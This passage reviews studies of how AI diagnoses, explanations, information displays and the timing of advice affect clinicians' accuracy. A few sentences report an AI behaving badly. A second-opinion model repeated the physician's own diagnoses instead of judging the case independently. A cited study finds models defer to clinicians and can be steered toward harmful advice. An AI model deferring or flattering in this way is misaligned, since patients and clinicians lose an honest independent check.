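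Physicians improved by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, correctly reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". However, the difference could easily be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the explanation to four points better.

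One advantage of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08. A physician who knows which diagnoses are more likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

#### Were the physicians really resistant to wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that medical experience protects against bad advice. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and catches a bad explanation by checking the AI against that diagnosis.

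In this experiment, though, the diagnosis the physician had in mind was usually wrong. A physician who replaced it with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI would score zero both times. Accuracy started near zero, so it could not fall far, however much physicians relied on the AI.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who never got a case right when the AI got it wrong. This measure has the same weakness, because each physician saw only two or three cases with a wrong AI diagnosis. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each such case correctly, would still miss all of them about 70% to 78% of the time and be counted as deferential.

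The researchers also recruited 320 medical students to compare people with different levels of training on the same task. The share who counted as deferential was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study, treats this as evidence that resistance to bad advice grows with clinical experience. That may be true, but weaker diagnostic skill among students would produce the same gap even if both groups relied on the AI equally. A better test would count how often each person switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

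### Heat maps, tumour outlines and more detail

Before language models could write fluent reasons, most explanations of medical images were pictures. In an influential 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether such explanations would protect clinicians from a model with a systematic bias. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news release from the University of Michigan's IHPI, reported that the explanations did not protect them.

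Other studies found little benefit from image explanations even when the model was not deliberately biased. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes an experiment in diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw the AI's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw heat maps and a score for each region of the face. The AI support had limited impact on diagnostic performance, although participants found it useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, combined marked regions with text. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses when the AI gave these explanations than when it gave none, but Xu and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding that explanations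 did not significantly change final accuracy.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a broader systematic review, reports more favourable results. Of the 34 studies it found that measured an effect on decision-making, 23 reported a positive one. However, only six studies measured safety, of which two had positive results, two negative, and two mixed or neutral.

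#### Four amounts of explanation for breast cancer

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, varied the amount of explanation shown with an AI's diagnosis. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists with some oncologists and breast surgeons, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant in five rounds of ten images. The AI had been 81% accurate in testing. Participants had no AI in the first round. The second round gave the AI's diagnosis, the third added a probability for each class, the fourth added the location of any tumour, and the fifth marked that location at low and high confidence.

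Clinicians were more accurate in every AI round than without AI. Their accuracy was about 74% with the diagnosis alone and no different with probabilities. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the screen added the tumour's location and stayed about that low in the last round, where clinicians also took roughly 55% longer than with the diagnosis alone.

The detailed explanations may have caused this fall in accuracy, but the study's design leaves other possibilities open. Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so the most detailed explanations came when people were most tired. The fall was seven points, less than one image in ten, and a slightly harder set of images could have caused it. Rezaeian and colleagues also did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI output, so we can't tell whether clinicians rejected more good advice in the later rounds or followed more bad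 advice. A designer would respond to those problems differently.

### Why the results conflict

Written reasoning helped radiologists, did the least for primary care physicians, and both helped and harmed medical students and lay people. The studies differed in their participants, what the explanations contained and whether people could check them.

#### Expertise

Expertise does not seem to explain the differences. The radiologists averaged nearly 14 years in medicine, yet when a wrong diagnosis headed the AI's ranked list, they still gave that diagnosis most of the time. The primary care physicians averaged six years and seemed unaffected by wrong advice, but any harm would barely have shown up in the task they were given.

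Knowledge did not protect the medical students either. Explanations reduced accuracy most among students who had chosen the right drug before the AI recommended a wrong one. People who don't know the answer are already likely to be wrong, so bad advice can't lower their accuracy much. Expertise probably helps people spot errors, but it also means they start with more right answers that they could abandon. A study that reports only accuracy can't separate these two effects.

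#### The kind of explanation

The two experiments used closely related language models to write the explanations, but in different ways. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the reasoning and the diagnosis together, so the reasoning could improve the diagnosis. In the dermatology experiment, a separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, justify it whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

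This difference could explain why reasoning helped in one study and not in the other. A justification written after the diagnosis can change how believable the diagnosis is, but cannot correct it. A hospital comparing products should therefore ask whether the software used the explanation to produce the answer or added it afterwards. An explanation used to produce the answer is not necessarily safe, because GPT-4o supplied both the advice and the reasons in the medical student experiment, and wrong advice still became more convincing.

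#### Facts the clinician can check

An explanation might work better if it pointed to facts that a clinician could confirm, but the evidence for this is weak. Radiologists can compare a tumour outline with the image underneath, yet the outlines did not improve accuracy in the breast cancer study. In the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the explanation was sound and 94% when it was faulty. If they checked the reasoning, its faults did not deter them, perhaps because they recognised that the diagnosis was correct.

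Checking the facts in an AI's explanation would catch a misread number but not a bad judgement based on correct numbers, as one of the drug cases shows. A 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack had raised cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another blood fat. The AI gave 70% to atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% to fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides. Its explanation quoted the laboratory results correctly, and a student could have confirmed them in seconds. But the results supported either drug, and the hard part was deciding which result mattered more.

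The same thing happened with a harmless mole that the AI called a melanoma. The written explanation was that one half did not match the other, and the mole did look abnormal.

An explanation can help someone catch an error only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that language models' explanations don't, because the models write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. More accurate models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Newer models are right far more often than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so explanations would probably help more than they harm by a wider margin today.

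As an alternative, Xu and colleagues propose showing clinicians the findings that conflict with the AI's suggestion when their first diagnosis differs from the AI's. For the injured girl, the screen would show her falling blood pressure beside a recommendation not to transfuse. The conflicting finding would have to be hard to miss, since students in the space-capsule experiment opened the readings that contradicted the AI and still did not take them in. None of these experiments tested a screen that highlighted evidence against its own recommendation.

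## Designing an information display that helps without a recommendation

Organizing the facts may not be enough to improve a clinician's reasoning, since the trauma clinicians were right about as often with an information display as without AI. Researchers have proposed having the AI test the diagnosis the clinician is considering, or take over the most laborious part of the work as the case unfolds. Controlled tests of these ideas have mostly involved lay people and pilots, and studies with clinicians have mainly recorded their preferences.

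### Testing the clinician's own hypothesis

Software that recommends an answer and then defends it gives little help to a clinician who disagrees. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative, evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering. Miller bases it on research suggesting that experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely explanations, then look for facts that support or undermine each one.

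In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman has been breathless for two days. The screen lists her findings and marks the abnormal ones, including a temperature of 38.1°C, fast breathing, swelling in both legs and a weight 4 kg above last month's. It also dims the diagnoses that fit badly, leaving pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lungs undimmed.

When the doctor suspects pneumonia and selects it, the software lists the fever as evidence for it and the swollen legs and weight gain as evidence against. When the doctor then selects heart failure, the software lists the swollen legs and weight gain as evidence for it and the fever as evidence against. The doctor adds information the software lacks, such as a grandson with a chest infection, and decides. Miller also wants the doctor to be able to record the evidence and the rejected alternatives, so that a colleague can reconsider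 the diagnosis later.

Dimming the unlikely diagnoses goes beyond displaying information, because it marks the remaining three as worth considering. If the correct diagnosis is dimmed, the doctor may never select it.

The evidence against a diagnosis matters most in this design. Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for facts that would disprove it.

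Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are infrequent, have fairly high stakes and leave time to explore, which excludes most trauma-room decisions. When Miller described the two kinds of adviser at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred the one who simply gives an answer. But Miller expects people to choose the easier format when they have real decisions to make, and concedes that they may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations.

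### Weighing the evidence

To sort findings into "for" and "against", software can calculate a weight of evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used this method to build a working version of evaluative AI, and *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applied it to images of skin cancer. For a finding x and a diagnosis h, the weight is

log [P(x if h is true) ÷ P(x if h is false)]

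A finding's weight is positive if it supports the diagnosis and negative if it counts against it. Suppose 60% of patients with pneumonia have a fever, compared with 15% of those with one of the other two conditions. The ratio is 4, so the weight of fever is the base-10 logarithm of 4, or +0.60. If 20% of pneumonia patients and 50% of the others have swollen legs, the ratio is 0.4 and the weight is −0.40. For a patient with both findings, the weights add up to +0.20, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 1.6. A doctor who had put the chance of pneumonia at one in three should now put it at about 44%.

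Adding the weights is valid only if the findings are independent once the diagnosis is known. Swollen legs and sudden weight gain can both come from retained fluid, so software that counts each in full counts much of the evidence twice.

A display that shows the weights for every diagnosis also reveals the software's recommendation, because anyone can add them up and see which diagnosis has the highest total. A user who trusts the weights will usually arrive at the same answer, even if the display doesn't state it.

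### Supplying information as the case unfolds

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader approach called process-oriented support. Designers first find out which part of a decision people struggle with, then build the AI to help with that part. A recommendation is optional and comes late, when it can confirm or challenge a view the person has already formed.

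An emergency doctor may struggle most with collecting facts scattered across a record. When the breathless woman arrives, the screen shows her vital signs beside those from her last clinic visit. Twenty minutes later, her breathing rate has risen from 22 to 28 breaths a minute, and the screen marks the change. When a nurse records her weight, the software compares it with last month's and shows the 4 kg gain next to the note about her legs. A blood test for heart strain appears as "pending" until the result arrives.

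The doctor does not have to name a hypothesis, and the software does not sort anything by diagnosis. The trauma display, which added findings as the voice reported them, worked similarly. Zhang and colleagues treat evaluative AI as a special case, suited to decisions where the hard part is comparing hypotheses.

For a pathologist, the hard part may be finding a tiny tumour in a huge image. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that takes the pathologist to suspicious areas without showing how the AI classified them or how confident it was. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. If the pathologist finds no tumour in these areas, they can be fairly sure the rest of the image is clear.

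### Lay people who had to work out the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked members of the public which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. The help was an on-screen explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", with or without a recommendation. Each person answered three questions on the same nutritional fact, first without help, then with it, and then without it again.

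The researchers measured improvement as a fraction of the improvement possible. Someone who went from 60% right to 74% gained 14 of a possible 40 points, or 0.35. The last column shows how much the same people later improved on facts for which they had received no help beyond being told whether their answer was right.

| Help | Improvement with help on screen | Improvement later, without help | Later improvement on unhelped facts |
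|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after giving a first answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved the immediate decision, but people learned more than with no help only when they had to work out the answer from the explanation. The result held in a repeat of the experiment with new participants. However, each row of the table comes from a separate group, so the table does not show that explanations alone led to better immediate decisions than recommendations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations (0.39) than those who enjoy it less (0.26).

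The simulated AI was never wrong, so the experiments could not measure over-reliance. The explanations also came close to giving the answer. For the breathless woman, the equivalent would be displaying "sudden weight gain suggests heart failure" instead of just her weight.

#### When the evidence misleads

Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, using an AI that was wrong half the time. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price category with no prediction.

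| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence on all three prices had significantly better Brier scores, which penalise confident mistakes, than either of the other groups. They took about 18 minutes for the whole task, no longer than the others. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it, apparently because they could not tell which price it supported. So hiding a recommendation but leaving its explanation on the screen can make a poor information display.

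The advantage of showing evidence instead of a recommendation depended on how often the AI was wrong. People shown evidence on all three prices avoided the AI's wrong answer 20.6 percentage points more often than people shown a prediction, but missed its right answer 6.6 points more often. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer had chosen the right one, recommendations would have produced more correct answers with an AI that was right more than 76% of the time (20.6 ÷ (20.6 + 6.6)). This assumes people would have treated a better AI's output the same way. Several current models name the right diagnosis more than 76% of the time in simulated consultations.

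Showing people evidence for and against could also mislead them. In a follow-up in which 95 other people explained their answers, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price and strongly opposed a high one, but the correct answer was high. Everyone who saw evidence on all three prices chose medium.

### Pilots and the wet runway

Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested process-oriented support on 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot had to choose another airport in three situations. Every pilot had a table of nearby airports with their weather and runways. Eight had only the table, eight also had recommendations, eight had a table that highlighted possible problems throughout the flight, and eight had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

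In one situation, Hamburg airport had closed and the software favoured Hanover, but it did not account for the many other planes that would also be heading there. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

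Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) later reported that the highlights led to less over-reliance than recommendations, but a difference between four pilots and six could easily be due to chance.

The plain table, itself an information display, did best. The highlights may have done some harm. They marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runway safe. One looked at Hanover partly because of the colour. Thirty of the 32 pilots, including those with the plain table, valued having so much information in one place.

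### What clinicians have tried

#### A sepsis score they ignored

For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse whose hospital used an AI risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All six ignored the score. It often rose after the clinician had diagnosed sepsis and started antibiotics, and one emergency physician said following it would leave the department "three to four hours behind". It also produced many false alarms and did not help them decide what to do next.

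The clinicians wanted help earlier in the process, such as a reminder to consider sepsis or advice on which tests to order. The researchers built a prototype called SepsisLab that forecasts the patient's risk over the next four hours, with a band showing the uncertainty. It also ranks the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow that band most. Before ordering a test, a clinician can select it and preview how its result might change the forecast.

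Six clinicians tried the SepsisLab prototype and liked it, but the study did not measure whether they diagnosed sepsis sooner or more accurately. SepsisLab leaves the diagnosis to the clinician, but it also recommends tests, such as measuring lactate, so it is not purely an information display.

#### Letting clinicians replay what the AI flagged

In a more recent study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed three clinicians at a Norwegian clinic that screens babies for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. They also followed the developers of an AI that estimates a baby's risk from a three-minute video. When the developers asked what explanations they wanted, the clinicians could not say. The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a few seconds of video together, and built a graph showing the AI's risk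 score for each five-second stretch of the video.

The clinicians used the graph to find and rewatch the moments that had raised the score. For one baby, the AI gave a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, but the clinicians had judged the risk low. One clinician asked, "what did I miss?", watched again and assessed the baby's movements further. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of it, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

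That is a risk score with a way to check it, and the clinicians saw it only after making their own decision. The study covered nine babies and did not establish who was right about any of them. It shows that clinicians will go back to the evidence when a display makes that easy. A designer might have doubted this after the space-capsule experiment, in which students overlooked readings.

#### Checking an X-ray against known examples

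*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) did measure accuracy. In two-factor retrieval, the clinician sees the AI's diagnosis and four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it, then judges whether the new X-ray matches. In the test, 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians each read 12 chest X-rays, three in each format. The AI's diagnosis was correct for two thirds of the X-rays. The final column below uses that proportion to combine the published figures.

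| Shown with the X-ray | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis and retrieved images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues give the overall accuracy with retrieved images as about 70%, but that figure covers only the cases the AI got right. The images' small advantage over the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. The images also did not noticeably help physicians catch the AI's mistakes, even though that was their purpose.

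The researchers also broke down the results by specialty and experience. When the AI was right, radiologists scored about 65% with retrieved images, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with a heat map. Other physicians scored about 70% with either the images or the heat map. Physicians with up to ten years' experience scored about 70% with the images, and those with more experience scored about 65%. These groups are small, and the radiologists gave only about 50 answers per format when the AI was right, so a five-point difference amounts to two or three answers.

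When physicians had little confidence in their answers, they got about 30% right with retrieved images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heat map. But they rated their confidence after seeing the AI's output, so the format could have changed which answers fell into the low-confidence group. Like the similar images shown beside skin diagnoses, the retrieved X-rays always illustrated the AI's answer. The experiment did not test whether showing examples of several possible diagnoses, without an AI diagnosis, would help.

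### Why patient history helped radiologists more than AI probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history improved their diagnoses. The probabilities helped in some cases and did harm in others, with no reliable improvement overall.

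The researchers traced the disappointing result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated its output as independent of that reading. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds and decides that a shadow has a 70% chance of being pneumonia, and the AI's estimate is also 70%. If the two estimates were independent, combining them would give about 84%. But both are based on the same image, so the right figure may be little more than 70%.

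A note that the patient has had a fever for three days gives the radiologist information that isn't in the image, and doctors have long practice in using such facts. This supports giving clinicians relevant information they would otherwise lack. It is weaker evidence for rearranging information they already have, because the history was ordinary clinical information that no AI had selected or organised.

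### Choosing what goes on the screen

#### What to highlight

Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed three doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. The clinicians wanted trends more than single readings, and one doctor suggested grouping problems by organ system. A nurse pointed out that a textbook blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some patients, so a display that uses one normal range for everyone will highlight the wrong values for those patients.

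The pilots' red runways show the danger of marking everything that crosses a threshold. Designers could reserve strong colours for findings that would change the decision, but they would have to guess which decision the clinician faces. The pilots selected the type of emergency, and the software adjusted its highlights to match. Clinicians could similarly enter the main complaint on a hospital display, although a wrong choice would distort all the later highlights. Some facts will also never appear on the screen. The Bristol clinicians relied heavily on looking at the patient from the end of the bed.

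#### Whether to show missing data

A blank space can look like a normal result. The safest remedy is probably to label a missing finding "not measured" or "pending" where its value would appear, but none of these studies tested how such labels affect accuracy. Listing every missing item would make the important ones hard to find. Ranking them, as SepsisLab does, avoids this but steers clinicians towards particular tests. SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty, which may not match how much they would change the patient's treatment, because a test can make a forecast more precise without moving it across any threshold for action.

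#### Whether to show evidence against the leading diagnosis

Rudolph's study of anaesthetists gives a reason to show the evidence against a diagnosis, and the house-price experiment with lay people provides some support. A designer should also show the evidence for and against the main alternative diagnoses. If the screen shows only the objections to pneumonia, the doctor may take it as a recommendation to diagnose something else.

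The approach also depends on the clinician thinking of the right diagnosis. Zhang and Reicherts describe an investment experiment in which participants wrote their own plan and a language model commented on it. Their portfolios were slightly better diversified than those of people who received recommendations, but participants found the recommendations a better source of new ideas. A doctor who never considers a blood clot will not ask for the evidence on one, so the software needs some way to raise the possibility.

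Language models can easily produce evidence about any diagnosis a clinician types in, but they may favour the one the clinician suggests. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician who argues for a different diagnosis can push a model towards harmful advice as well as accurate advice. An information display built on such a model could present one-sided evidence for the clinician's first guess. Before adopting the software, a hospital can check for this by entering a wrong diagnosis for each of a set of old cases and seeing whether the software still shows the strongest evidence against it.

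## When to show the AI's output, and what that does to speed

Designers can show AI output before the clinician forms a view, while the case unfolds, or after the clinician's first answer. A language model that answers before the clinician has made a first guess can't repeat that guess, but the clinician may repeat the model's answer.

### What the clinician sees first tends to stick

If the software shows "heart failure" as soon as the doctor opens a breathless woman's record, the doctor may read her swollen legs as confirmation and give little thought to her fever. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first idea they encounter and move away from it less than the evidence warrants.

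A doctor who has to answer before seeing the AI's output, and writes "pneumonia", anchors on that answer. Reopening a finished decision takes effort, so the doctor may dismiss the AI's answer of "heart failure". But the disagreement is also a sign that the case deserves a second look. When the AI agrees, the doctor gets no such sign, even if both are wrong.

If the AI's output builds up during the case, the doctor sees it while still forming a view, which should weaken both anchors. But the doctor then has to read a screen while examining a patient.

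Time pressure seems to make people stick more closely to whichever came first, the AI's output or their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with lay people. Rastogi and colleagues showed people AI predictions at the start, and people moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed people advice after they had given a first answer, and people accepted the advice more often when they had more time.

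### Do clinicians revise a first answer?

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their findings first, then saw the output and could revise.

Radiologists who saw the output at once agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. Overall agreement understates the effect because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would also have agreed 89% of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap came from findings that needed no urgent care, and it almost disappeared for critical findings (67% and 65%).

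Accuracy differed only slightly between the groups, which were small. Overall, it was 91% when the AI's output was shown immediately and 90% when it was shown afterwards. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues considered the reference answers most reliable, accuracy with immediate output was higher when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and lower when it was wrong (62% versus 66%).

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output rarely changed their answers afterward. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, and those 70 were about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. The screen showed the AI's output for all 33 findings at once. Showing only the disagreements might have prompted more rechecking.

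Kidney specialists and other doctors revised their answers far more often in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). The 53 participants in the AI group listed up to three diagnoses for each case, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and then changed 47% of their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it 85 out of 178 times. The cases were very hard, so the doctors had good reason to doubt their first answers.

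Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from the AI. This figure may understate the risk of being misled, because the 69 seem to include every right first answer, even where the AI agreed and could not have misled anyone. The published margins of error imply about 270 answers in the AI group, about 69 of which began right.

In the same trial, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The AI group's accuracy rose from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% after them, a gain of 32 percentage points. Compared with a separate group without AI, which scored 37.2%, the gain was 20 points. The AI group included more trainees, and its members may also have put less effort into initial answers they knew they could revise.

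### A language model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians the AI's output before they answered with showing it afterwards. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. For 27 physicians, the AI gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as Google or a medical reference site, then gave the AI the case and their answers.

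Two physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The percentages below are average scores on that scale, so 85% doesn't mean that physicians diagnosed 85% of cases correctly.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | – |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
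| AI as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The trial therefore does not support a rule that clinicians should always commit to a diagnosis before seeing AI output.

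The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers. Nobody took a second look without AI, so the group's seven-point gain includes any benefit of looking at a case twice. These physicians probably did not hold back on their first answers, because physicians in an earlier trial with the same cases had a similar median score of 74%.

#### The combined summary

In both orders, the system could then combine the two opinions in a table. The table listed each diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and included a short critique with the evidence for and against. Physicians in the second-opinion group saw the table straight away, while those in the first-opinion group could choose to view it.

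A summary like this makes disagreements hard to miss, but the trial can't show whether it improved decisions, because no group used the AI without the summary. The system also failed to produce the summary in 10% of second-opinion cases. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the gain, because the earlier trial found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But only 8% of the new participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience with AI could explain part of the difference in results.

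#### A second opinion that was not independent

The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample drawn from two of the cases, the AI's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Physicians who wanted a second opinion therefore often got their own diagnoses back. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* also warns that a model can defer to a clinician's view.

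Designers could avoid the problem by giving the AI only the case at first, then adding the physician's answer to build the summary. The trial did not test this, so its results may understate the value of second opinions.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians thought aloud. They made the best diagnoses when they received AI advice after making their own diagnosis, and the worst with no advice. Those who made their own diagnosis first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

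The AI's accuracy may help explain the conflict. Clinicians benefit more from being able to spot bad advice when the AI gives it more often. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, so anchoring on its output would usually have helped.

### Responsibility at the moment of disagreement

Asking clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's output does little good if they then ignore that output or accept it uncritically. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether telling physicians who was responsible for a diagnosis would change how they handled disagreements with the AI. The study randomised 105 licensed physicians and analysed 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each of four groups.

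Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. They gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw advice and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If its diagnosis differed from theirs, they could revise their own.

The control group received no statement about responsibility. The full-responsibility group read that the physician was responsible, and the equal-responsibility group read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

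| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Accuracy was lower under equal responsibility, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The wider confidence gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

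Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they calculated it answer by answer, a gap of 0.040 is hardly possible for a group that got 28% of its answers wrong, because physicians would have needed almost no confidence in those answers. The figures make more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy. That would put average confidence at about 74% in the control group, 76% in the dynamic group and 88% in the equal-responsibility group. The reminders improved physicians' accuracy but hardly changed their confidence, while shared responsibility raised their confidence without improving accuracy.

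Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their answers more often than those in the other two groups, but one of these groups had the lowest accuracy and the other the highest. To learn whether its clinicians are rechecking well, a hospital therefore has to count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, not just total revisions. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure this. They also warn that reminders could lose their effect as clinicians get used to them.

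All four groups gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment supports a way of handling disagreements but provides little evidence about the best time to show advice.

### AI output during a consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested software that listened to a consultation and continually updated a list of possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the software and some without help. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

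Physicians could list up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the AI took 10.7% longer on average, perhaps because physicians had more to read and more questions to ask.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time when they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time when they could not. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The 38.8% is how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI independently.

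### Three ways to measure speed

A study can measure the time to a first answer, the time to a final answer, or the total time including reading the AI's output. In this invented timeline, three doctors each see the breathless woman, and all reach the correct final diagnosis of heart failure.

| | First answer | Final answer | Finished with the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information display | 1:00 | 2:00 | 2:00 |
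| Recommendation after a first answer | 1:10 | 1:10 | 2:10 |
| Recommendation first | 1:30 | 1:30 | 1:45 |

The doctor with the information display says "pneumonia" after a minute, then notices the weight gain and changes the diagnosis. The second doctor answers "heart failure", then spends another minute reading a recommendation with the same diagnosis. The third reads the recommendation before answering, then briefly checks the record. Each format is fastest on one of the three measures. None measures how soon the patient gets treatment, which matters most in an emergency.

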